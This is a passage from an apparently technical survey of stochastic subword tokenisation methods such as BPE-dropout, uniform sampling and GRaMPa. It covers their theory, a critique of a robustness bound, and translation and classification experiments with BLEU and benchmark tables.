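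StochasTok-Uni would return each of these three segmentations equally often, but it is uniform only over the segmentations of a single token with a given number of splits. If a text has the canonical tokens `low` and `lo` and one split to place, StochasTok-Uni splits each token with probability 1/2, so it produces `low|l|o` half the time, and `lo|w|lo` and `l|ow|lo` a quarter of the time each. Uniform-K produces all three with the same probability, so it splits `low` two-thirds of the time. Uniform-K therefore tends to place more splits in tokens with more possible segmentations, which are usually the longer ones.

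### Segmentations out of reach

A method's support is the set of segmentations it can produce. Steger and colleagues use the word "revolution" to show that StochasTok's support has gaps. In their example, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution", so `re|vol|ution` is a valid segmentation. StochasTok splits tokens in two, so it would first have to produce `revol|ution` or `re|volution`. The vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution", so StochasTok can never produce `re|vol|ution`. StochasTok-Uni, Uniform-K and uniform sampling can all produce it.

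BPE-dropout has wider support. Within a word, it can return any segmentation whose tokens the merge list can build, because the random draws may drop every merge except the one required in each round. Some of these segmentations may still never appear in training. In samples drawn by Cognetta and colleagues, BPE-dropout returned `somet|hing` in about 0.01% of draws, so it would appear in training roughly once in 10,000 occurrences of "something". They also found that uniform sampling produced many more distinct segmentations of a word than BPE-dropout did at any dropout rate, even from far fewer draws.

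### Uniform sampling in translation

Cognetta and colleagues expected this greater variety to make training more effective. They tested this on translation between English and each of German, Romanian and French, with about 160,000, 600,000 and 2 million sentence pairs respectively. For each word, their uniform sampler has a fixed probability of drawing uniformly from all available segmentations, and otherwise keeps the canonical one. They set this probability to 10% to match the share of words that BPE-dropout segments non-canonically, and to 25% to match MaxMatch-Dropout.

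The table shows BLEU scores averaged over three runs. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models for German received random segmentations on both the English and German sides, while those for Romanian received them only on the English side.

| Segmentation in training | English to German | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 28.44 | 23.56 |
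| BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 | 29.37 | 23.98 |
| BPE, 10% of words uniform | 30.05 | 23.83 |
| BPE, 25% of words uniform | 30.16 | 24.13 |
| WordPiece | 28.41 | 23.52 |
| MaxMatch-Dropout, q = 0.3 | 29.13 | 23.95 |
| WordPiece, 10% of words uniform | 29.18 | 24.32 |
| WordPiece, 25% of words uniform | 29.43 | 24.10 |

Every random method beats the fixed segmentation it started from. Uniform sampling's advantage over dropout is smaller and less regular. At the matched rate of 10%, it beats BPE-dropout by 0.68 points for German and loses by 0.15 for Romanian. From Romanian into English, with random segmentation on the source side only, BPE-dropout scored 32.13 and the two uniform versions 31.92 and 31.85. Uniform sampling does better more often on COMET, which uses a neural network to predict human ratings, but usually by a small margin. On French, the largest dataset, the improvements were smaller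 and less consistent. Cognetta and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, so the German result is promising but not conclusive, and the differences of a tenth or two elsewhere are weak evidence.

Even when both methods alter the same share of words, uniform sampling usually splits an altered word into more tokens than BPE-dropout does. Any improvement in scores from uniform sampling could therefore come from more varied tokenisations, finer splitting or both.

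Cognetta and colleagues expected uniform sampling to bring an improvement partly because it should use the vocabulary more evenly. They measured this with Rényi efficiency, which rises as token frequencies in the text become more equal. However, sampling uniformly from the segmentations of each word does not make tokens equally frequent. For English to German with the BPE vocabulary, uniform sampling scored 0.4731 and 0.4719, slightly below the 0.4747 of BPE-dropout.

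### Why an even draw favours short tokens

Bauwens and colleagues explain why, and conclude that uniform sampling is the wrong goal. There are more ways to cut a word into many small pieces than into a few large ones, so uniform sampling mostly returns small pieces. If every possible piece were in the vocabulary, it would cut at half of the gaps between letters on average. In long words, about half of all tokens would then be single letters, a quarter would have two letters and an eighth three.

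They argue that such segmentations are largely redundant, since a model learns much the same from one nearly letter-by-letter split of "tokenisation" as from another. Longer tokens carry more meaning, and segmentations with different numbers of tokens make the model combine different amounts of information for the same word. Uniform sampling also roughly doubles the number of tokens, which roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention, where the model compares every token with every other.

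GRaMPa counts segmentations as exact uniform sampling does, but can then favour longer tokens. For "low", the counts give the first token "l" a probability of 1/2, and "lo" and "low" 1/4 each. GRaMPa raises these probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one. At τ = 1, all four segmentations are equally likely. At τ = 5, the first-token probabilities become about 36%, 32% and 32%, and the chance of `l|o|w` falls from 25% to 18%. A negative τ favours first tokens that leave fewer ways to continue. At τ = −10, `l|o|w` has a probability of 16%.

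GRaMPa also has a minimum token length, which it relaxes when a string would otherwise have no segmentation. With a minimum of two letters, the left-to-right version returns only `low` or `lo|w`. The minimum length therefore makes some segmentations impossible, while τ only changes how probable segmentations are.

Bauwens and colleagues tested these settings on small DeBERTa-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They trained each model on 50,000 English documents, then fine-tuned it on eight language tasks. Half the words were segmented with GRaMPa and the rest kept their canonical segmentation. The table shows average scores over the eight tasks for vocabularies built with BPE and with UnigramLM. The baselines are BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 and Kudo's sampler limited to the 64 best segmentations.

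| Method | BPE vocabulary | UnigramLM vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.85 | 67.71 |
| Uniform (τ = 1, no minimum) | 66.66 | 68.03 |
| τ = 5, no minimum | 68.21 | 68.16 |
| τ = −10, no minimum | 65.97 | 68.69 |
| τ = 1, minimum of two letters | 70.25 | 70.31 |
| τ = 5, minimum of two letters | 67.42 | 70.48 |
| τ = −10, minimum of two letters | 67.27 | 70.51 |

The minimum length accounts for most of the improvement. It raises the average in every pairing except τ = 5 with the BPE vocabulary, while changing τ has no consistent effect with BPE and only a small one with UnigramLM. With the UnigramLM vocabulary, the largest gain was on QQP, which tests whether a model can identify questions with the same meaning. The score rose from 68.1 with Kudo's sampler to 75.0 with GRaMPa at τ = 5 and 77.6 at τ = −10, both with the minimum length. The gain was smaller in dependency parsing, where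 the model identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. It attached 82.1% of words correctly with Kudo's sampler and 86.1% with GRaMPa at τ = 5 and the minimum length.

Bauwens and colleagues repeated the parsing task with about 15% of words misspelled in the training text, the test text or both. On average across these conditions and the clean one, all six GRaMPa settings beat the baseline by 0.1 to 4.0 points with the UnigramLM vocabulary, and three of the six beat it with the BPE vocabulary.

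When Bauwens and colleagues used the BPE vocabulary, plain uniform sampling scored about two points below BPE-dropout, whereas Cognetta and colleagues had found it better for German translation. The two experiments differ in more than the task. Bauwens and colleagues resegmented about half of all words with GRaMPa, compared with about 11% with BPE-dropout, and kept the segmentation random during testing. Their uniform model was therefore tested on far more resegmented words, so its lower score does not show that it learned less from training.

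## Why random segmentation might make a model robust: theory and measured representations

Training on random segmentations might make a model robust in two main ways. The model might learn what small fragments mean, or it might learn to treat all segmentations of a word alike. Both explanations start from the objective that training maximises.

### What the training objective rewards

Subword regularisation, as Kudo defined it, maximises

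E[log P(y | x)],

the average log-probability of a translation y given a source sentence x, over random segmentations of both. Provilkov and colleagues keep this objective.

Suppose a source word has two segmentations, which the sampler returns equally often. The model gives the correct translation a probability of 0.8 from one segmentation and 0.2 from the other. The average of the natural logarithms is (ln 0.8 + ln 0.2)/2 = −0.92, and the logarithm of the average probability is ln 0.5 = −0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, and the two are equal only if all the probabilities are equal. Subword regularisation maximises the average of the logarithms, −0.92 in this example. Kudo calls this a "marginalized likelihood", although that name better fits the logarithm of the average.

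The choice between them matters for robustness. The logarithm of the average is the same for a model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two segmentations as for one with 0.5 on both. The average of the logarithms, which training maximises, is higher for the second model (−0.69 against −0.92), so training favours a model that does equally well on both. Raising the lower probability also improves the objective more. An increase from 0.2 to 0.21 adds 0.024, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.81 adds only 0.006.

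However, the training objective weights each segmentation by how often the sampler returns it. If a model gives the correct translation a probability of 0.8 from almost every segmentation, but 0.001 from one that comes up once in 10,000 draws, this failure lowers the objective by only 0.0007. A segmentation the sampler cannot return has no effect. The objective therefore rewards average-case robustness under the training scheme, and any improvement in the worst case depends on the model generalising beyond the segmentations that are sampled often.

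### Summing over segmentations

The objective means something slightly different when the model must also produce random segmentations, as a language model does if its training text is randomly segmented. The probability of a string, called its marginal probability, is then the sum of the probabilities of all its segmentations. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.08 to `low`, 0.02 to `lo|w`, and almost nothing to the other two segmentations. The marginal probability of "low" is 0.10, and its logarithm is −2.30.

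If the sampler returns `low` and `lo|w` equally often, training maximises their average log probability, which here is (ln 0.08 + ln 0.02)/2 = −3.22. Adding ln 2, which measures the randomness of the draw and does not depend on the model, gives −2.53. This is a lower bound on the log probability of the string, ln(0.08 + 0.02) = −2.30, so improving the objective raises the bound. The bound becomes exact when the model splits the probability equally, as the sampler does, with 0.05 for each segmentation.

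Gastaldi and colleagues prove that if encoding and then decoding texts restores their original distribution, a model that converges on the correct distribution of token sequences also yields the correct distribution of texts. Random segmentation meets this condition, because every sampled sequence decodes to the text it came from. But the result is not a reason to expect robustness. It concerns probabilities in the limit of perfect training, and it requires summing over all the segmentations of a text.

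Almost everyone scores a text by its canonical segmentation alone. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that this confuses the quality of the model with the quality of its tokeniser. The exact sum over all segmentations is impractical to compute for long texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) later proved that computing it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Cao and Rimell estimated the sum by importance sampling. They drew segmentations from a UnigramLM tokeniser and divided the model's probability for each by the chance of drawing it, so the probability of a segmentation with a one in 25 chance of being drawn is multiplied by 25.

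The models were trained on canonically segmented English and German news. Using 128 sampled segmentations per document lowered the estimated perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 22.62 to 22.56 on English news and by 1.9%, from 179.20 to 175.87, on scientific abstracts. Only about five of the 128 samples contributed much to the estimate.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, extended the comparison to models with other tokenisers. They used the language model to propose segmentations one word at a time, and measured the reduction in bits per character when all segmentations count. For GPT-2, the reduction was 0.45% on Wikipedia and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, it was 0.10% on French and 1.31% on Basque. For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, the canonical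 segmentation had more than 99.9% of the word's probability. The exceptions were mostly long, rare words such as "temnospondyls".

These small savings accumulate over longer texts. GPT-2's saving on Wikipedia is 0.005 bits per character, or 5 bits over 1,000 characters, which makes the marginal probability 2^5 = 32 times that of the canonical segmentation. The canonical segmentation therefore has only about 3% of the total probability for the whole passage, although it has nearly all of the probability for most single words. This is close to the 2.7% that Vieira and colleagues found for one short passage.

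All these models were trained on one segmentation per text. The gap should be much larger for a model that has learned to produce random segmentations. BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 keeps `low` as a single token 81% of the time, so a model that matched this distribution perfectly would give the canonical segmentation 81% of the word's probability. The canonical share falls to 1.5% for twenty such words in a row. Scoring this model on canonical segmentations alone would understate its performance.

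A small gap means that a model rarely expects non-canonical input, but the model may still understand it. Cao and Rimell came closer to testing understanding by looking at words that occur more than once in a document. A model normally predicts a repeated word more easily because it can copy the earlier occurrence. They compared repeats that kept the earlier segmentation with repeats that had a new one. The table shows the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word.

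| Text and words | First occurrence | Repeat, same segmentation | Repeat, new segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all words | 4.19 | 2.59 | 16.69 |
| News, words of several tokens | 12.15 | 4.11 | 20.40 |
| Scientific abstracts, all words | 9.94 | 3.97 | 14.93 |
| Scientific abstracts, words of several tokens | 17.56 | 5.41 | 18.03 |

Repeating a word makes it much easier for the model to predict if the segmentation stays the same. If the segmentation changes, the model predicts the word no better than one that has not appeared before, and often much worse. This suggests that the model fails to connect the two segmentations. However, the model also gives unusual splits a low probability, which would raise the loss even if it had identified the word. The experiment therefore shows that canonical training ties the model's predictions closely to one segmentation, but it does not measure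 how much of the word's meaning is lost. Cao and Rimell suggested sampling segmentations during training to fix this, but did not test it.

### Learning what fragments mean

According to Kudo, random segmentation helps by teaching a model how words are composed, for example that "books" consists of "book" and "s". He also compares it to data augmentation in image recognition, where a model trains on flipped or cropped copies of a picture and learns that the content stays the same. Provilkov and colleagues write that they also wanted to teach composition, not to make the model robust by adding noise.

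Their evidence comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its tokens. Tokens that the model uses in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Plain BPE seldom leaves some fragments as separate tokens, so these fragments get little training and their embeddings may reflect their meaning poorly. BPE-dropout sometimes uses these fragments where plain BPE would use a larger token.

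Provilkov and colleagues trained two English-to-French models on four million sentence pairs, one with BPE and one with BPE-dropout, and listed each token's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. For the fragment "withdra", the neighbours in the BPE model included "aimed", "molecules" and "publishers". In the BPE-dropout model, they included "withdraw", "withdrawn" and "withdrew", as well as "retire", which has a related meaning but a different spelling.

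Character 4-gram precision measures how closely a token's neighbours resemble it in spelling. It is the share of four-character sequences (4-grams) in the token's ten neighbours that also occur in the token itself. For example, "withdrawal", a neighbour of the token "withdra", has seven 4-grams, and four of them ("with", "ithd", "thdr" and "hdra") occur in "withdra". Across the vocabulary, precision was 0.18 for the BPE model and 0.29 for the BPE-dropout model.

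The models also differed in where they placed rare tokens. When Provilkov and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the BPE model's rare tokens mostly lay apart from the others, but the BPE-dropout model showed no such separation. Gong and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern as in the BPE model, with a rare word's neighbours being mostly other rare words, whatever their meaning.

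This is good evidence that BPE-dropout changes the embeddings of rare fragments, but weaker evidence that the embeddings capture what the fragments mean, because 4-gram precision measures spelling. Similar spelling often goes with similar meaning, as with "withdraw" and "withdrawn", but the BPE-dropout model's neighbours for "comptroll" include the unrelated "troll" as well as "comptroller". For a common word like "meeting", the neighbours were sensible in both models, such as "meetings" and "conference".

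If the model represents fragments better, it should also handle typing errors better, because they break words into fragments too. Provilkov and colleagues found larger translation gains on misspelled text than on clean text, but they did not test whether the embeddings caused those gains, for instance by transferring the embeddings to a model trained with plain BPE.

### Learning to treat segmentations alike

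The other explanation concerns the layers that process the embeddings. Each layer combines information from different tokens into new lists of numbers, the model's internal states. For `l|ow`, the model starts with separate embeddings for "l" and "ow", neither of which has to resemble the embedding of "low". If the later layers combine the two into nearly the same state as `low` produces, the rest of the computation can proceed as usual.

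Steger and colleagues measured whether training has this effect. They drew 50 segmentations uniformly at random for each of the 1,000 most common English words. At every layer, they scaled the state at the word's last token to length one and calculated its distance from the state for the canonical segmentation. A distance of 0 means the two states point in the same direction, about 1.41 means they are perpendicular, and 2 means they point in opposite directions.

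They compared their one-billion-parameter Llama model before fine-tuning with versions fine-tuned on canonical and on random segmentations of the questions about letters in words. Fine-tuning on random segmentations brought the states closer together than they were in the original model, especially in the deeper layers, but fine-tuning on canonical segmentations did not. The canonical result shows that practice with spelling questions is not enough to produce the effect.

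This fits the training objective, which is highest when the model predicts the right answer equally well from every segmentation. Making the internal states alike may be the easiest way to achieve that. The finding also suggests that robustness does not depend on better embeddings. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and normally leaves the embeddings unchanged. If they used it this way, the change must have come from the layers after the embeddings. Better embeddings may matter more for models trained from scratch, such as those of Provilkov and colleagues.

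The first of three reasons for caution is that the measurements compare each word only with itself. If fine-tuning pulled the states of all words closer together, the distances would shrink without the model becoming better at recognising a particular word. Comparing these distances with those between different words would show whether this had happened.

The fine-tuning questions also drew on the 1,000 most common English words, so the model may have learned to match segmentations only for words in those questions. The measurements don't show whether it does so for other words.

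Finally, the distances are averages over random segmentations, which say little about the worst one.

### A bound on the effect of token edits

Steger and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, their Theorem 6.2. It concerns adversarial risk: for each input, take the segmentation within k token edits that changes the model's output most, and average the size of that change over all inputs. The theorem states that this risk is at most

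γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k.

W is the matrix of token embeddings, ‖W‖ measures how much it can stretch its input, and d is the number of values in each embedding. C₁ and C₂ depend on the sizes of the model's other weight matrices. The factor with d has little effect, since it is 1.004 for d = 512. Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of edits only doubles the bound.

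The proof has four steps:

1. Write a sequence of n tokens as a table with one column per token and one row per vocabulary entry. Each column has a 1 in the row of its token and 0 everywhere else.
2. Replacing one token changes one column by a distance of √2, so replacing k tokens changes the table by at most √(2k).
3. Multiplying the table by W gives the embeddings, which therefore change by at most ‖W‖ · √(2k).
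4. The rest of the model stretches this difference by at most (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂.

The second step assumes that every edit replaces one token with another in the same position, but splitting a token also adds a position. Suppose a text consists of `low` followed by 100 other tokens, and an attacker splits `low` into `lo|w`. The canonical table has 101 columns and the new one has 102, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Adding an empty column to the end of the shorter table makes subtraction possible, but every token after the split is still one place further along in the new table. If no two neighbouring tokens are the same, all 102 columns differ, and the total difference is √203, or about 14.2. The edit distance is 2, so the proof's bound on the difference is only √4 = 2.

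Placing the empty column next to `low` would line up the unchanged tokens and bring the count of changed columns back to two, but the model does not receive an empty column, and it uses the position of each token. The split moves every later token one place further from the tokens before the split. The proof has no term for position, so it cannot account for this shift. Its second step works only if the new segmentation has the same number of tokens and leaves every unchanged token in its place, as when `lo|w` becomes `l|ow`.

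The theorem as stated also omits a factor of n, the number of tokens in the text, which multiplies one part of C₁ in the proof. With 100 tokens, that part is 100 times as large in the proof as in the theorem as stated. If an attacker may make one edit for every ten tokens, k also grows with n, and for long texts the bound grows roughly as n^1.5.

Even a corrected version would cover only a one-layer model, whereas the Llama model in the experiments has many layers. In a bound of this kind, the stretching factors of successive layers multiply, so the bound for a deep model could easily be too large to be useful.

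A more basic difficulty is that the proof never uses the fact that both token sequences spell the same text, which is the reason to hope for robustness to segmentation. Replacing `low` with `cow` counts as one edit, while splitting `low` into `lo|w` counts as two. The bound therefore allows a larger change in output for the split than for the different word.

The bound also has no term for how the model was trained. Training could affect it only by changing the sizes of the weight matrices, which Steger and colleagues do not report for their canonical and stochastic models. They argue instead that stochastic training smooths the embedding space, and cite the smaller distances between internal states as a sign of lower sensitivity. But they measured average changes, and a bound on adversarial risk depends on the largest change that any permitted segmentation can cause.

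The theorem therefore supports only the claim that, in a one-layer model that ignores position, there is a limit to how much the output can change when k tokens are replaced one for one in a text of fixed length. This limit is lower if the weights are smaller. The theorem does not support Steger and colleagues' conclusion that their theory confirms a reduction in adversarial risk from stochastic tokenisation. The evidence for that reduction comes from their experiments, in which models kept more of their accuracy under a search for damaging segmentations after stochastic fine-tuning than after canonical fine-tuning.

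## Training experiments on translation and language understanding

Researchers first tried random segmentation in machine translation, and later in models that classify or label text. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, so they are only an indirect guide to today's large language models. But models of this size need little enough compute that researchers can train them in matched pairs, one on canonical and one on random segmentations.

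In nearly all of these tests, the finished model received canonically segmented text. The tests therefore measure how well random segmentation works as a regulariser, a change to training that helps a model do better on text it has not seen. A few also measure robustness to misspelled or informal text, but not to different segmentations of the same text.

### What a BLEU score measures

BLEU compares a machine's translation with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of words in the machine's version that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the machine's version is shorter than the reference.

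If the reference is "she left the house before noon" and the machine translation is "she left the house at noon", the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. The fourth root of their product is 0.54, giving a BLEU score of 54. The translation "she left the house by noon" would also score 54, although it is closer in meaning. Researchers reduce the effect of such cases by adding up the counts over a test set of a thousand sentences or more.

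Small differences in BLEU are weak evidence of better translation. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by about 0.8 BLEU points, human judges agreed with BLEU's ranking about 60% of the time. Agreement rose to 70% at 1.4 points and 80% at 2.3 points. BLEU is more reliable when one system is an improved version of the other. For such pairs, a 2-point difference matched the human ranking about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems. A model trained with BPE-dropout and its plain BPE counterpart are closely related in this way.

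Scores from different papers are not comparable. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of calculating BLEU, which is more than most of the gains below.

### Twelve translation directions

Provilkov and colleagues trained the base Transformer, a standard translation model at the time, from scratch. For each of twelve translation directions, they trained one version with plain BPE, one with Kudo's sampler (*l* = 64, α = 0.1) and one with BPE-dropout.

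| Direction | Sentence pairs | BPE | Kudo's sampler | BPE-dropout | Gain over BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 31.78 | 32.43 | 33.27 | 1.49 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 30.83 | 32.36 | 32.99 | 2.16 |
| English to Chinese | 209,000 | 20.48 | 23.01 | 22.84 | 2.36 |
| Chinese to English | 209,000 | 19.72 | 21.10 | 21.45 | 1.73 |
| English to French | 232,000 | 39.37 | 39.45 | 40.02 | 0.65 |
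| French to English | 232,000 | 38.18 | 38.88 | 39.39 | 1.21 |
| English to Arabic | 231,000 | 13.89 | 14.43 | 15.05 | 1.16 |
| Arabic to English | 231,000 | 31.90 | 32.80 | 33.72 | 1.82 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 27.41 | 27.82 | 28.01 | 0.60 |
| German to English | 4.5 million | 32.69 | 33.65 | 34.19 | 1.50 |
| English to Japanese | 2 million | 54.51 | 55.46 | 55.00 | 0.49 |
| Japanese to English | 2 million | 30.77 | 31.23 | 31.29 | 0.52 |

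BPE-dropout beat plain BPE in every translation direction, by 1.3 points on average, and each difference was statistically significant. Human judges would probably notice the gains of two points or more but could easily miss a gain of half a point.

BPE-dropout has a smaller advantage over Kudo's sampler. It did better in eight translation directions, by at most 0.92 points, and worse only from English to Japanese. The difference was not significant in the other three. Provilkov and colleagues suggest that Japanese and Chinese may need segmentation designed for those languages. Kudo reported larger gains for his sampler than this table shows, which Provilkov and colleagues attribute to his vocabularies of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. They say these vocabularies are too large for small datasets and weakened the plain models he compared his sampler with.

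Random segmentation also needs more training. Provilkov and colleagues trained every model until it converged, which for Chinese to English took 39,000 batches with plain BPE and 100,000 with BPE-dropout. This fairly compares the best each method can do, but a developer with a fixed computing budget may see a smaller gain.

Hiraoka later repeated part of this comparison on datasets of 130,000 to 210,000 sentence pairs, translating German, Vietnamese and Chinese to and from English. BPE-dropout improved on BPE by 1.3 to 2.0 points, and MaxMatch-Dropout improved on WordPiece by 1.0 to 2.1. More than one team has therefore found the benefit for small datasets, and with more than one tokeniser.

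### Where the gain ends

Provilkov and colleagues trained English-to-French models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset to see how the gain from BPE-dropout depends on the amount of data. They also varied which language's tokenisation they randomised.

| Sentence pairs | BPE | Dropout on English only | Dropout on French only | Dropout on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 26.94 | 27.98 | 27.71 | 28.40 |
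| 500,000 | 29.28 | 30.12 | 29.40 | 29.89 |
| 1 million | 30.53 | 31.09 | 30.62 | 31.23 |
| 4 million | 33.38 | 33.89 | 33.46 | 33.85 |
| 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 | not tested | 33.66 |

With 250,000 pairs, dropout on both languages adds 1.46 points. With 16 million, it lowers the score by 0.71, while dropout on the English source alone still adds 0.45. This is the pattern one would expect of a regulariser. Random segmentation makes it harder for a model to fit chance patterns in its training text, which helps less when the model has plenty of data because it is less prone to do so.

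Provilkov and colleagues speculate that a translation model benefits more from understanding varied input than from training on different ways to write the same output. Randomising the output also has a drawback, because the model must learn to divide its probability among several token sequences for each translation. With 16 million pairs, that drawback may outweigh the remaining benefit. Insufficient training is another possible cause, since the model with dropout on both languages received 400,000 batches at this size, compared with 600,000 for the one trained on 4 million pairs.

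The dropout rate p is another limit, because models trained at a high p could not translate canonically segmented text. The toy word "low" shows why. BPE-dropout produces "low" as a single token with probability (1 − p)², which is 81% at p = 0.1, 25% at p = 0.5 and 1% at p = 0.9. At inference, "low" is always a single token. A model trained at p = 0.9 has rarely been trained on that token, so the token's embedding may still be close to its random starting value.

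The failure comes from the mismatch between training and use, not from small pieces in themselves. Provilkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that read single characters translated better than models with larger tokens, if they trained for long enough. The failure also shows that training on many segmentations of a word does not guarantee robustness to all of them, since the model here fails on the canonical one.

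### Misspelled input

Provilkov and colleagues tested robustness by adding typing errors to the source sentences. They altered each word with 10% probability by removing a character, inserting a random one or replacing one with another. None of the models had been trained on these artificial errors.

| Direction | BPE: clean | BPE: misspelled | Loss | BPE-dropout: clean | BPE-dropout: misspelled | Loss |
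|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.41 | 24.45 | 2.96 | 28.01 | 26.03 | 1.98 |
| German to English | 32.69 | 29.71 | 2.98 | 34.19 | 32.03 | 2.16 |
| English to French, 4 million pairs | 33.38 | 30.30 | 3.08 | 33.85 | 32.13 | 1.72 |
| English to French, 16 million pairs | 34.37 | 31.23 | 3.14 | 34.82 | 32.94 | 1.88 |

BPE-dropout has its largest lead in this test, 2.32 points, on misspelled German. But it was already 1.50 points ahead on clean German, so only 0.82 points of that lead come from greater robustness to the errors. The gain in robustness is larger for English to French with 4 million sentence pairs, where misspellings widen the lead by 1.36 points, from 0.47 to 1.83.

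Across the four rows, BPE-dropout reduces the damage from misspelling by 28% to 44%. The benefit persists with 16 million pairs, where the gain on clean text is small. A developer with plenty of data might therefore still use BPE-dropout on the source side if users are likely to make typos.

Park, Sung and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with Kudo's sampler in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*. They trained French-to-English models on 232,000 sentence pairs and misspelled between 10% and 50% of the words in the test sentences. They also proposed training on segmentations chosen to be difficult for the model. For each selected word, their method uses the gradient of the training loss to estimate which segmentation would increase the loss most, and trains on that one.

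| Training | Clean | 10% misspelled | 30% misspelled | 50% misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed segmentation | 37.9 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Kudo's sampler | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| Difficult segmentations | 38.5 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

The three models score nearly the same on clean text, so almost all of the difference between them on misspelled text reflects robustness. Random segmentation helps, but the model still loses more than 60% of its score when half the words contain an error. Training on difficult segmentations helps much more. In one example, Park and colleagues misspelled the French words for "windows" and "size". The model with fixed segmentation produced "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve", and the one trained with Kudo's sampler produced "Small fentress, a dehumanizing tail". The model trained on difficult segmentations correctly translated the phrase as "Small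 windows, a dehumanizing size".

This fits the training objective, in which rare segmentations have little influence however badly the model handles them. Searching for difficult segmentations during training gives them more weight. Park and colleagues tested the resulting models on misspellings but not on damaging segmentations of correctly spelled text, so their experiment doesn't show how well the models handle the worst-case segmentations.

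They also used text from Reddit, which contains real errors and slang. With no further training, Kudo's sampler improved translation between English and French by 0.8 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 on the ordinary test sets. Reddit differs from the training text in topic and style as well as spelling, so these gains may partly reflect better handling of unfamiliar subjects.

### Fine-tuning encoder models

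An encoder model reads a text and assigns it one or more labels, such as "positive" for a review. Developers usually pretrain the model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of labelled examples. Using random segmentation only in fine-tuning takes little compute, but by then the model has been trained only on canonical segmentations.

Hiraoka fine-tuned English, Korean and Japanese versions of BERT with MaxMatch-Dropout on twelve classification tasks, choosing the dropout rate for each task on separate development data. The BERT scores for one Japanese task duplicate those for another, which leaves eleven usable results. Scores improved on all eleven tasks, by 0.5 points on average, but by less than 0.3 on seven of them. Four gains were statistically significant. The largest, from 83.22 to 85.43, was on a Korean task of judging whether two sentences have similar meanings,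 which has only 519 test examples.

The same method raised scores much more for a small network that Hiraoka trained from scratch. Its average gain on these eleven tasks was 1.8 points, and its score on a Korean topic-classification task rose from 62.44 to 70.08. BERT gained only 0.35 points on that task. Pretraining had probably already given BERT much of the benefit of random segmentation.

Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2021), in *Multi-view Subword Regularization*, used random segmentation when fine-tuning multilingual models on English examples, then tested the models in other languages. Such models often split words into more pieces in other languages than in English. XLM-R, for instance, keeps "excitement" as a single token but splits its German equivalent into `Auf|re|gung`. Training on split English words might therefore help the models with other languages.

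Their method, Multi-view Subword Regularisation, gives the model each example twice, once with the canonical segmentation x̂ and once with a random segmentation x′. Training minimises

−½ log P(y | x̂) − ½ log P(y | x′) + λD,

where y is the correct label. The first two terms reward the right answer from each segmentation. D, the consistency loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a yes-or-no question has the answer "yes", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 from the canonical segmentation and 0.6 from the random one. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. If the two predictions were the same, D would be zero. Ordinary subword regularisation encourages agreement between segmentations only indirectly, whereas this loss penalises disagreement itself.

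The table shows average scores on five tasks from XTREME, a collection of tests in many languages. The random segmentation column gives results with BPE-dropout for multilingual BERT and with Kudo's sampler for XLM-R.

| Model | Canonical only | Random only | Both, with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 67.3 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| XLM-R base | 71.1 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| XLM-R large | 76.1 | 76.5 | 77.2 |

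The largest gain on a single task was 2.5 points, from 83.1 to 85.6, for multilingual BERT on paraphrase detection. Random segmentation alone accounts for 1.9 of these points. XLM-R large gained nothing on one of the two question-answering tasks. Gains were generally larger for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, but random segmentation alone made multilingual BERT worse in English on all five tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch with pretraining. Adding the canonical segmentation generally reversed the loss. Their method roughly doubles the computation needed for fine-tuning.

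Removing the consistency loss lowered multilingual BERT's average from 68.8 to 68.2, so more than half of the gain over canonical training comes from seeing both segmentations. Removing the canonical term lowered accuracy on one question-answering task from 66.3 to 25.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to find answers only in randomly segmented text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with random segmentation alone also had no canonical term and scored 64.7. That model used a dropout rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2 and had no consistency loss, and either difference may matter.

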